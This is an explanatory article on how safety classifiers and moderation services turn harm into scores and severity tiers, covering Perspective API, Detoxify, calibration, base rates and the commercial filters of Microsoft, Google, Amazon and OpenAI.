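# Harm severity scales in safety classifiers and content moderation policies

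## How does a moderation system turn harm into a number?

Content moderation means deciding what people may publish on a website, social network or game server, and what happens to posts that break the rules. Large services receive far more text than their staff can read, so they pass much of it through a safety classifier, a program that estimates whether a piece of text belongs to a harmful category such as harassment or hate speech. Chatbot companies use the same kind of program to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The estimate is usually a harm score, a number from 0 to 1 for one kind of harm. Some systems instead return a severity tier, one of a few ordered levels such as low, medium and high. The operator chooses the score or tier at which the system acts, called the threshold.

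### From a rule to an action

Suppose someone comments, "Whoever wrote this is an idiot. Try paying rent for once," under a newspaper article about housing. The newspaper has a written policy against personal attacks, but the policy alone doesn't settle whether this comment is one. "Idiot" insults the author, but many readers would shrug it off, and the second sentence is an argument of sorts. Somebody has to decide what counts as an attack. With a classifier, people called raters do most of that long before the comment arrives, when they label example texts.

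In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) turned Wikipedia's rule against personal attacks into a question for paid crowd workers: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They tested several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters. At least ten raters then judged each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Agreement was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Choosing the wording by agreement helps produce clean data, but the question raters answer most consistently may not be the closest to what Wikipedia's editors meant by their rule. The researchers shared this concern because they knew little about their 4,053 raters, who might interpret "personal attack" differently from the Wikipedia community.

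Suppose seven of ten raters call a comment an attack. The developers can record either the majority verdict, "attack", or the fraction, 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers both ways, and those trained on fractions did better, even at predicting the majority verdict.

The classifier learns by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs are close to the raters' labels. The Wikipedia models used short runs of letters or words, each weighted by how often it appeared in attacks. Later systems convert each word into a long list of numbers that reflects how people use it, and feed those lists to a neural network. Many of these classifiers receive only the text, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before, so the rent comment gets the same score whether a stranger or the author's sister wrote it.

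Suppose the rent comment scores 0.83 for toxicity, the category of rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. Whether that score measures how bad the comment is or only how likely it is to belong to the category is a separate question. The Coral Project, whose commenting software dozens of news publishers came to use, set a default toxicity threshold of 0.8. Its plugin warned the writer and rejected comments above the threshold, so it would reject the rent comment. A site that had raised the threshold to 0.9 would publish it.

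Platforms can use scores for more than rejecting comments. According to Jigsaw (2021), the Google unit that built the classifier, *The New York Times* used scores to sort comments for its human moderators and to approve the ones most likely to pass. The gaming platform FACEIT used the same classifier to issue warnings and bans, which users could appeal to a human. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes a browser plug-in that let readers set their own threshold and hide whatever they found too toxic, while the website itself removed nothing. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because models will always make some mistakes. For chatbots, OpenAI offers developers scores for both the user's prompt and the model's answer, but the model writes the answer regardless of the scores, and the developer's program then determines whether anyone sees it.

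### Counting the mistakes

Now suppose the newspaper's moderators read 1,000 comments that have already been through the system and decide for themselves which ones break the policy.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 45 harmless comments that the system flagged are false positives, and the 20 harmful ones it missed are false negatives. The base rate, the share of harmful comments in the collection, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

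Three ratios measure how well the system did, each with a different denominator. Recall is the share of harmful comments that the system caught, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flagged, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that were harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. The last two figures reflect the same 45 wrongful flags. A person who posts a harmless comment has a 5% risk of being wrongly flagged, but more than a third of the flagged comments that a moderator reviews are harmless.

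Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 5%, but only 1% of comments are harmful. Among 10,000 comments, the system catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision falls to 80 out of 575, about 14%, because harmless comments make up a larger share of the total, even though the classifier is no worse than before.

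Real collections look more like this second case. In the random sample of Wikipedia comments that Wulczyn and colleagues labelled, 0.9% were attacks. At the threshold they chose, 0.425, their classifier flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments, but 37% of the comments it flagged were not attacks. To have enough attacks to train on, they had added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked, which raised the share of attacks in the full labelled set to 11.7%. Developers often enrich their data this way, but precision measured on an enriched test set will overstate precision on ordinary traffic.

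Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Two systems tested on posts from the social network Bluesky balanced these errors very differently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 random posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. Every post that Bluesky's own moderation service had flagged was unsafe, a precision of 1.00, but its recall was only 0.12. Google's Gemini 3.5, with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, reached a recall of 0.67 at a precision of 0.55. The researchers conclude that the language model substantially outperforms the deployed service. Their conclusion holds on F1, which combines precision and recall with equal weight, with scores of 0.60 for Gemini and 0.22 for Bluesky's service. A platform more concerned about wrongful flags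 might give precision more weight. The sample also contained only 27 unsafe posts, so catching one more or one fewer would change recall by almost four percentage points.

The last term, calibration, describes whether scores match actual frequencies. A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the texts it scores 0.8 are harmful, and likewise at every other score. A classifier can sort texts well without being calibrated. If a calibrated classifier's scores and the threshold are both halved, the system flags the same comments as before, but 80% of the comments scored 0.4 are now harmful. Anyone who reads that score as a probability of harm will underestimate that probability by half. Calibration also depends on how common harmful comments are in the collection. Scores calibrated where half the comments are harmful will be far too high where only one in a hundred is.

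### The rise and closure of Perspective API

Much of what researchers know about harm scores comes from one product, Jigsaw's Perspective API, a service that other programs call over the internet. Rieder and Skop trace it to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a wave of online harassment in the games world. The method and part of the data came from the Wikipedia labelling project, a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. The project's researchers presented it at a conference in April 2017. Raters judged the toxicity of comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

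Jigsaw launched Perspective on 23 February 2017. *The New York Times* and Wikipedia had been working with it for months, and *The Economist* and *The Guardian* had just signed up. From the start, publishers or even readers could choose the threshold. Roberts (2017) tried out a few phrases for a *Fortune* report, *Check Out Alphabet’s New Tool to Weed Out the ‘Toxic’ Abuse*. "Nice work, libtard" scored 4%, while the harmless "life's a bitch" scored very high. Lucas Dixon of Jigsaw replied that the aim was a tool good enough that people with decent comments would stop holding back, not perfect accuracy.

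Publishers had a practical reason to use Perspective. In 2016, *The New York Times* had enough staff to open comments on only about 10% of its articles. Adams (2018), in a Google blog post titled *New York Times*, reported that Perspective had let the paper triple that number. Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021 and eventually covered 18 languages.

Researchers also adopted Perspective, but more as a measuring instrument. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 treated it as a system to test or beat, 50 used it to measure how people talk online, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter those models' training text. The rest were critiques of the tool. Jigsaw's head of engineering told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used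 Perspective on their models' output and training data. It was free, responded within a tenth of a second and returned a single number that was easy to use. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it became the standard for these reasons and because everyone else was using it, not because anyone had shown that it measured toxicity well. They also acknowledge that its faults are easier to find because Jigsaw published far more about its tool than its closed competitors did about theirs.

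Perspective ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. After the closure, nobody will be able to score new text or recheck old results, so Hartmann and colleagues have released a fixed set of Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets.

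### What is taking its place

The closest substitute for Perspective is the commercial moderation endpoint, a web service that works in much the same way. OpenAI's is free and returns a yes-or-no flag plus a score for each of 13 categories, from harassment to graphic violence. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that rules based on particular scores may then need recalibration. Chance and Chang (2026) point out in *Policy Over Purpose* that a developer can read the category definitions but can't see where the boundary for flagging lies.

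Guard models are classifiers, now usually built on a language model, that screen the prompts or answers of another model. *GLiGuard* (2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, with introducing the approach. Their outputs vary. Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category, out of 14. WildGuard, from the research institute AI2, gives three yes-or-no verdicts (harmful request, harmful answer, refusal) without naming a category. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy and a text, and calculates the probability of a violation from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as its next word. The usual cut-off is 0.5.

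The newest option is a general language model, or one trained to follow policies, with the operator's own rules in its prompt. On the forum software Discourse's *Google Perspective API* page, staff recommend moving to language-model moderation because it is more flexible and cheaper. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one such model, which in its simplest setting reads a policy and a text and returns 1 if the text violates the policy or 0 if it doesn't. The operator can change the policy in an afternoon, without labeling new data or retraining the model.

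When a model outputs only 0 or 1, there is no score to compare with a threshold, so an operator who wants fewer false positives has to rewrite the policy. In the Bluesky test, adding detailed rules to a bare list of categories roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. Length is also a constraint. Majumdar and colleagues counted 26,298 words in Meta's moderation policy and 3,014 in Bluesky's, while the guide to gpt-oss-safeguard puts the best length at 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with reasonable results up to about 10,000. Somebody therefore has to shorten a long policy before the model can apply it well, and whoever does so is also deciding what counts as harm.

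Moderation systems still use scores. Policy-reading models are slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI first screens traffic with small, high-recall classifiers and sends only what they flag to the larger models. According to the same guide, a traditional classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples is likely to outperform a policy-reading model on its particular task.

Three questions remain whichever tool a moderation system uses. The first is whether the number measures how bad a text is, the program's confidence that the text is harmful, or how many people would object to it. The second is whether the same number means the same thing for a comment by a gay man about his own life, a comment in African American English, and one in Hindi. The third is whether it is worse to remove a harmless comment or to leave up an insulting one. Every threshold, or policy used in place of one, depends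 on someone's judgement about this.

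## What does a toxicity score of 0.8 mean?

Jigsaw defines a toxicity score as an estimate of the share of people who would call a comment toxic, not how toxic it is. Perspective's documentation described the score as "how likely it is that a reader would perceive the comment" as having a given attribute, such as toxicity, insult or threat. In its example, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic.

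A user of Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, quoted that passage on GitHub and asked whether Detoxify's scores were also probabilities or represented "the extent of the toxicity". The answer was that they were probabilities, and that 0.7 was a reasonable threshold to start with, depending on how well the user could tolerate each kind of error.

### How votes become a training target

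The definition follows from how Jigsaw built its training data. Raters judged the degree of toxicity on a four-answer scale, which *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) lists with its numerical values: very toxic (−2), toxic (−1), unsure (0) and not toxic (1). Jigsaw then reduced their answers to the share of raters who had called the comment either toxic or very toxic. According to a copy of Perspective's documentation reposted by ModsysML, 3 to 10 raters judged each comment, and a comment that six out of ten tagged as toxic got the label 0.6.

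Suppose ten raters judge three comments:

| Comment | Very toxic | Toxic | Not toxic | Share of raters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild insult | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Vicious insult | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Veiled threat | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The two insults get the same label, so the classifier isn't trained to score them differently. Training on the average rating would separate them, but the threat would get the lowest score of the three, even though everyone who noticed it gave it the worst rating available. An average combines how bad a comment seemed with how many people saw anything wrong with it, and a threat that only its target understands will score low whether the classifier is trained on labels or on average ratings.

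Raters could also vote "toxic" for different reasons. Jigsaw's public definition requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving someone away. Rieder and Skop quote instructions to raters that joined the two conditions with "or otherwise". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this made rudeness alone enough for a vote. One rater may object to a swear word and another to a threat, and each vote adds the same amount to the label.

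### A mild insult and a veiled threat

Real comments show the same pattern. "haha you guys are a bunch of losers" has a toxicity score of 0.89 in a Hugging Face dataset. It comes from Civil Comments, an archive of public comments that Jigsaw paid raters to label. Few people would call it a serious harm, but nearly everyone can see that it's an insult. By contrast, *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) quotes a line about the US having "finally cut bait on the occultist blood suckers". Raters gave it a low average toxicity score, presumably because many of them didn't recognise the reference to Jews.

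*Toxicity Score Examples*, published by the software vendor Protecto, lists scores from the company's own classifier. "You're really dumb, aren't you?" scores 0.96 for toxicity, "If you make this mistake again, I will kill you" scores 0.83, and "Watch your back, or you'll be sorry" scores 0.49. A site with a threshold of 0.9 would remove the insult and publish the death threat. Protecto also gives a separate threat score, which is 0.81 for the death threat and 0.26 for "Watch your back". Checking that score as well would probably catch the explicit threat but miss the veiled one.

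Google warns developers about this problem. The safety filters for its Gemini models rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and block content based on that probability, regardless of severity. Google's *Safety settings* page compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." Google says the first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, while a developer might consider the second more severe. These are illustrations, and Google gives no measured scores for them. A setting such as "Block few" blocks only content with a high probability of being unsafe, but a developer could easily choose it thinking that it allows mild material and blocks the most severe.

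A middling score is also ambiguous because it could reflect either disagreement among readers or uncertainty in the model. The documentation that ModsysML copied suggests that a publisher with many moderators might spend extra time on comments scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, "about which the model is uncertain". The same paragraph explains 0.9 as nine out of ten people considering the comment toxic, so 0.5 should mean that readers are split. A joke that reliably offends half its audience and a sentence in slang absent from the classifier's training data could both score 0.5. A moderator would want to treat them differently but couldn't distinguish them by the score alone.

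### What "severe toxicity" adds

Perspective also had a "severe toxicity" attribute, whose name suggests that it measures how toxic a comment is, which the main score does not. Rieder and Skop explain that it drew on the same ratings as the main score but targeted "very toxic" language. QCRI's *Perspective API* page describes it as much less sensitive to milder forms of toxicity, such as comments that use curse words in a positive way.

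This recovers some of what the main score loses. If the label is the share of raters who answered "very toxic", the vicious insult in the table gets 0.9 and the mild one gets 0. A newspaper that wants to tolerate rudeness but remove extreme abuse would be better off using this score than a high threshold on ordinary toxicity.

But the severe toxicity score is still a likelihood, just for a stricter category. More people are expected to put a comment that scores 0.9 in the top category than one that scores 0.6, but the first comment isn't necessarily worse. The veiled threat still gets 0.5, because half the raters saw nothing toxic in it. The top category also isn't divided further, so a stream of obscenities and a credible plan to kill someone can both be "very toxic".

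Raters also seldom agree that a comment is severely toxic. In analysis code for the Civil Comments data, the Community Data Science Collective converted the rater shares into yes-or-no labels and counted about 50,000 toxic comments, 1,000 threats and 8 severely toxic comments. The toxic comments made up 11% of the collection, so only 8 of roughly 450,000 comments were labeled severely toxic. A classifier trained on such data has almost no examples that most raters consider severe, which makes its high scores hard to test. Some commercial products instead return a separate severity rating, with its own definitions and problems.

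### Correcting for the base rate

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's 2017 technical documentation describes scores normalised to a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. A score of 0.8 is therefore the probability that a comment is toxic, assuming toxic and harmless comments are equally common. Ordinary comment sections don't have that balance, so a comment there with a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being toxic.

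The correction is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A score of 0.8 has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. In the evenly split dataset the odds before anyone reads the comment are 1, so the whole factor of 4 comes from the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds in a real collection are that factor multiplied by the collection's own odds:

corrected odds = score ÷ (1 − score) × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

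Suppose 8% of a forum's comments are toxic. The forum's odds are 0.08 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.087. A score of 0.7 has odds of 2.33, and 2.33 × 0.087 is about 0.203. Converting back to a probability, 0.203 ÷ 1.203 gives about 17%. The same calculation for other scores and base rates gives:

| Score | Half of comments toxic | 8% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 26% | 4% |
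| 0.9 | 90% | 44% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 62% | 16% |

On the forum with 8% toxic comments, a comment must score above 0.92 to be more likely toxic than not. If 1% of comments were toxic, it would have to score above 0.99.

These figures are correct only if the scores were accurate on the evenly split dataset and the forum's toxic and harmless comments each resemble those in the dataset, so that only the proportions differ. The second condition is doubtful for a gaming chat full of friendly swearing or a forum with its own slang. The calculation also requires the forum's base rate, which usually means labelling a random sample by hand. The results are averages over all comments with a given score, so they don't show whether a particular comment is toxic.

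The calculation also treats each comment as either toxic or not, for example by majority vote. If 0.8 meant that 80% of readers would object to a comment, the number of other toxic comments on the forum wouldn't matter. Jigsaw's "8 out of 10 people" and its evenly split dataset therefore suggest different readings, and researchers have adopted both. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) takes 0.8 to mean that around 80% of users would judge the content toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which tests whether language models continue a given sentence opening with toxic text, treats the score as a probability of toxicity because Perspective was calibrated with isotonic regression, a method that matches raw scores to observed frequencies without changing their order. This is reasonable for texts like the calibration data, but it doesn't apply to a collection with a different mix.

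Surveys can test whether a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 readers would find a comment toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When Perspective gave content a 90% likelihood of being toxic, only 50% of participants agreed. In a pilot with 80 comments from each tenth of the scale, the overall verdict was "not toxic" in every band up to 0.7 and "toxic" in every band above it. If scores matched the share of readers, six or seven in ten would have found comments scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 toxic, but at most half did.

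The 50% is close to the 44% in the table above only by coincidence. Kumar and colleagues deliberately sampled across the whole range of scores, so their collection had far more toxic comments than an ordinary forum. Their result also depends on the cutoff. Participants used a five-point scale, and a comment counted as toxic only if they rated it at least "moderately toxic". Including "slightly toxic" would have raised agreement. The "reader" in Jigsaw's definition is also an average over people who disagree. Other things being equal, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic.

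### Why the top of the scale can't rank texts

Another problem is that scores near 1 can differ very little even when the classifier's original outputs differ a lot. Detoxify's neural network first computes a logit, a number with no upper or lower limit, and the sigmoid function then converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 3 becomes 0.953, a logit of 5 becomes 0.993 and a logit of 7 becomes 0.999.

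Zhou (2026) encountered this while studying the worst outputs of language models in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. Four models each continued 30,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify scored the results. Zhou prints three high-scoring continuations by one of the models, Mistral-Nemo: a fictional murder threat (0.9956), a football supporter's rant about a losing team (0.9951), and a description of passengers shouting abuse in an argument with a driver (0.9978). Few people would call the three equally harmful, but all are full of swearing, and Detoxify assigns each a probability of nearly 1 of being toxic.

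Zhou solves the statistical problem by converting scores back to logits before doing statistics on them. In probability form, the data seemed to show that the models' toxicity had a heavy tail, meaning that extreme outputs were more common than a bell curve would predict. The heavy tail disappeared after the conversion because it had come from squeezing the scores into probabilities.

Converting the scores to logits doesn't make them a measure of severity. The three texts are now further apart, but the argument with the driver still ranks highest, followed by the murder threat and the football rant, with logits of about 6.1, 5.4 and 5.3. Zhou chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often the scores put texts in the wrong order. The crowding can be measured, and among the top 1% of Mistral-Nemo's scores, 14% were above 0.9 and 9% were above 0.95.

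If the score is a probability, three texts that almost everyone would call toxic should all score close to 1. This is a problem when someone needs to know which is worst, for instance to decide which of a thousand flagged posts to send to the police first.

Some researchers also apply one classifier's threshold to another as though the scores had the same meaning. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.6 for two versions of Detoxify because an earlier study had used 0.6 for Perspective. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels, but that alone doesn't make a Detoxify score of 0.6 equivalent to a Perspective score of 0.6.

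### Studies that treat the score as an amount

Writers often treat a score as both a likelihood and a degree of toxicity within a few lines. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023), a study of a social network popular with the American right, describes a higher Perspective score as "indicating more severity" and then calls the same numbers "likelihood scores". *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024) introduces a "probability score" and states in the next sentence that a higher score means a more toxic text. Zhou also calls Detoxify's outputs "severities". The documentation for OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a tool that removes high-scoring text from datasets, equates higher scores with higher toxicity. Amazon uses the name "severity score" for a number that, according to AWS's *Score definitions*,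 measures how closely a text matches a category.

A study that counts the comments scoring above 0.7 and calls them "more toxic" may have only its wording wrong, since the label doesn't change the results. Averages need more care. If scores are calibrated for the collection being studied, an average of 0.4 over 1,000 comments is an estimate that about 400 of them are toxic, but you can't tell from the average whether those 400 are petty insults or death threats. Without a base-rate correction, even the count is unreliable, because scores normalised to an even split will make the total too high on most forums.

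*Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) uses Perspective's score more carefully than most studies. It treats the score as a probability, as Jigsaw intended, and multiplies it by the probability that a Reddit reply was political to estimate the probability that the reply was both toxic and political. However, the study used a calibrated classifier for the political probability but did not calibrate Perspective's score. The resulting totals are probably too high, although a comparison between political and non-political replies may still hold if the error is similar in both groups.

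Averaging across attributes is harder to defend. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) combined the scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, insult and identity attack into one toxicity score per tweet. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), OpenAI's work on changing a model's behaviour with a small set of curated examples, averaged toxicity, severe toxicity, threat and insult into "total toxicity". The average of several probabilities isn't the probability of anything. Averaging also gives higher scores to texts that are bad in several ways at once. The five scores in Protecto's table average 0.45 for "You're really dumb, aren't you?" and 0.35 for "I will kill you", because the death threat contains hardly any insult or obscenity. PALMS supplemented its average with human ratings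 of the outputs.

*Personalized Content Moderation and Emergent Outcomes* (2024) simulated users with different sensitivities by hiding comments above different Perspective score thresholds. This assumes that a more sensitive user is one who also wants to avoid comments that fewer people would object to. No single threshold can represent someone who is frightened by threats but isn't bothered by insults.

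### Does agreement rise with severity?

There's a decent argument that this matters less in practice than in principle. Suppose every reader calls a comment toxic when it goes past their personal limit. A worse comment goes past more people's limits, so more of them vote "toxic" and the score rises. The share of votes would then be a rough measure of severity, even though nobody designed it as one.

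The argument holds only if readers recognise the harm and roughly agree on which comments are worse. Both conditions are plausible for open insults, but the first fails for coded slurs and veiled threats. Once every reader judges a comment toxic, making it worse can't add any votes, so comments of differing severity would crowd together at the top of the scale even without the sigmoid.

The most direct evidence comes from a contest that Jigsaw ran on the data-science website Kaggle. Raters judged which of two comments was more harmful, and contestants had to predict those judgments. Jigsaw supplied no training data, so contestants used older datasets. In *Which one is more toxic?*, Das, Saha and Das (2022) trained the same language model, BERT, on several of these datasets and compared the results on 150,000 test pairs.

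| Training data | What the labels recorded | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ruddit | People's ordering of comments by offensiveness | 78.4% |
| Wikipedia comments | Yes-or-no categories, weighted by hand | 78.8% |
| Civil Comments | Shares of raters, weighted by type of abuse | 77.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and the contest's winner reached 81.4% by combining 15 models. The strongest support for the defence is how close the three rows are. Labels made by asking people directly which comment was worse improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over labels based on shares of votes.

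A success rate of 78% corresponds to a moderate rank correlation of about 0.56 on Kendall's measure, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On this measure, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The result may overstate how well ordinary toxicity scores track severity, because Das and colleagues added severity weights by hand, and an unmodified Perspective score has none. In the Wikipedia data they gave 12 points for severe toxicity, 9 for identity hate, 8 for a threat and only 4 for plain toxicity. They used similar weights for Civil Comments.

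The same three models also did much worse on a separate set of about 30,000 validation pairs, choosing correctly only 60% to 61% of the time, a rank correlation of about 0.2. Das and colleagues don't explain the difference, but disagreement among raters may account for part of it. When the researchers reviewed their best model's 100 most confident mistakes, they agreed with the model's choice in 68 cases, considered the pair equally toxic in 29 and found the model wrong in only 3. They were judging their own system, but their review suggests that raters' choices are too noisy for any model to match perfectly.

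Researchers also cite two results that support using Perspective's score to decide whether a comment is toxic. In the Parler study, two coders labeled 200 posts, and the reported kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.7. The Reddit study cites earlier work in which Perspective did about as well as a single human judge. Neither result tests whether a comment scored 0.9 is worse than one scored 0.7. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* found that Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation scores broadly agree, but this adds little, because Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's own data and so is likely to agree with Perspective.

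A correlation between 0.2 and 0.56 is enough for some purposes. A moderator can reasonably read the highest-scoring comments first, since these will tend to be worse. A researcher can compare average scores for two large groups of comments on the same topic, from the same site and in the same language, and treat a clear difference as some evidence that one group is nastier. Checking a sample by hand would still be wise, because a difference in swearing could produce the same result.

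A toxicity score isn't enough to establish that a comment scoring 0.8 is twice as bad as one scoring 0.4, or to compare the severity of an insult and a threat. It's also a poor basis for deciding individual punishments. Even at the contest's better figure, the model picks the wrong comment in more than one pair out of five. A game that mutes players at 0.7 and bans them at 0.95 would ban players for the comments that are easiest to recognise as toxic, but might not penalise a player who quietly tells a teammate to watch their back.

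## What do severity tiers in commercial classifiers measure?

Several services newer than Perspective return a number called severity, but the companies use the word differently. Microsoft uses it for the consequences of showing a text, Google for the size of the harm, and Amazon for how closely a text fits a category. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has no severity score, and none of Perspective's scores measured how bad a comment was.

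### Microsoft's eight levels

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's screening service, checks text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and gives each category a level from 0 to 7. It can also merge neighbouring levels and return only 0, 2, 4 or 6, which Microsoft calls safe, low, medium and high. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the level should reflect "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". These are the levels for violence, with some examples shortened:

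| Level | What the text contains | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | Violent words in a general sense, harmless even for children | A recommendation of toy water blasters |
| 1 (safe) | Violent words in a general sense that context could change | Lions and tigers killing one another |
| 2 (low) | Fictional or real violence, not extremely graphic, with no endorsement of ill intent | "Physical punishment is a way to correct bad behavior" |
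| 3 (low) | Some graphic content, or prejudiced views on violence | "Some people just need to be slapped." |
| 4 (medium) | Excuses for abuse, threats, violent fantasies, medium gore | "Victims of abuse deserve to be hit." |
| 5 (medium) | Direct instructions for harming people | Advice to go to another city and shoot a stranger |
| 6 (high) | Extremist groups, mass killings, high gore, terrorist propaganda | "We must kill them all." |
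| 7 (high) | Praise for extreme violence, or training and recruitment for it | A plan to threaten a hospital with explosives |

The levels of this scale don't all measure the same thing, though few people would dispute its two ends. Up to level 3, the text becomes more graphic and more opinionated. Level 4 adds threats and excuses, level 5 adds practical instructions, and levels 6 and 7 cover terrorism. A calm, accurate description of a terrorist group could therefore score higher than a usable plan for killing one person, although the plan seems more likely to get somebody hurt.

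The definitions also overlap. A school essay on the Holocaust fits two definitions in Microsoft's shorter, four-tier scale, which lists history and education among the safe contexts for violent terms but puts historical references to the Holocaust in the medium tier even when the text doesn't endorse it.

Level 2 of the hate scale covers "positive characterization or protection of the identity groups", yet its example is "I hate you." Read literally, the definition places praise for a minority one level above a neutral statement and in the same low tier as stereotypes. It's hard to see how praise could have worse consequences than a neutral statement. The classifier may well score praise lower than the definition implies, but a developer who blocks everything from the low tier upwards has reason to test this.

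By default, Microsoft blocks medium- and high-severity content in all four categories, in both user prompts and model answers. Developers can move each threshold, but Microsoft's guides contradict each other about which direction is stricter. *Configure content filters* describes blocking low, medium and high content as the strictest configuration. A newer guide labels the setting that flags low severity and above "Least restrictive" and the one that flags only high severity "Most restrictive", so a developer who trusted those labels would choose the opposite of what they wanted.

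### Google's two scores

Google's cloud service gives each Gemini response two scores in every harm category. The probability score estimates how likely the response is to belong to the category, and the severity score estimates how harmful it might be. Both run from 0 to 1, and Google divides each into four bands, from negligible to high. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives friendly insults as an example of high probability with low severity, and medical or historical discussions that mention violence as an example of low probability with high severity.

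Despite its name, the default SEVERITY blocking method uses both probability and severity scores, and blocks a response if either reaches the threshold, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. It therefore blocks everything that probability alone would block, plus responses that are improbable but severe, which may be dangerous or may be history lessons. It still blocks the friendly insult because of its high probability score. A developer who wants to block only responses that are both probable and severe has to request the scores without automatic blocking and write the rule themselves.

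Google doesn't list the boundaries between bands, but its sample outputs give some idea of them. A severity score of 0.19 is negligible, 0.28 is low, and both 0.31 and 0.43 are medium. If the boundaries are the same in every category, medium severity begins at around 0.3, well below the middle of the scale, and the low band is at most 0.12 wide. The probability bands seem to be different, since a probability of 0.23 is negligible and 0.72 is medium. A developer can't assume that 0.5 is "medium" on either scale, or that the same number falls in the same band on both.

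Google's developer API blocks on probability alone and doesn't return severity. Google's cloud console doesn't use severity either. With the threshold at medium, the same answer could therefore reach the user through one Google product but not another. Many developers will see no blocking from these filters, because Google leaves them off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, on the grounds that the models are already safe enough for most uses.

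### Amazon's match score and OpenAI's flags

In June 2026, Amazon added a way to check individual steps of an AI agent's work. An agent is a program that carries out a task by calling tools and acting on the results. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), AWS promises "numeric severity and confidence scores". The severity score has six possible values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. AWS stresses that this score measures the strength of the match, not the model's certainty. The service doesn't block anything, so developers must choose the threshold and the action.

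A strong match isn't necessarily a severe harm. "You are an idiot" could reasonably score 1 for insults, since few sentences fit the definition better. The service also scores attempts to manipulate a model. A textbook attempt to make a chatbot swear could score higher than a subtle attempt to make it leak passwords. AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry*, the technical reference for these manipulation scores, blurs this difference by describing higher values as "greater severity".

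Amazon's standard content filters instead sort text by confidence into none, low, medium and high. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains high confidence in hate as a high likelihood that the statement is hateful. A low-strength filter blocks only high-confidence content, and raising the strength to high also blocks medium- and low-confidence content. The default in Amazon's console is medium strength for the five harm categories, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, documentation from Turbot, which sells tools for managing cloud accounts.

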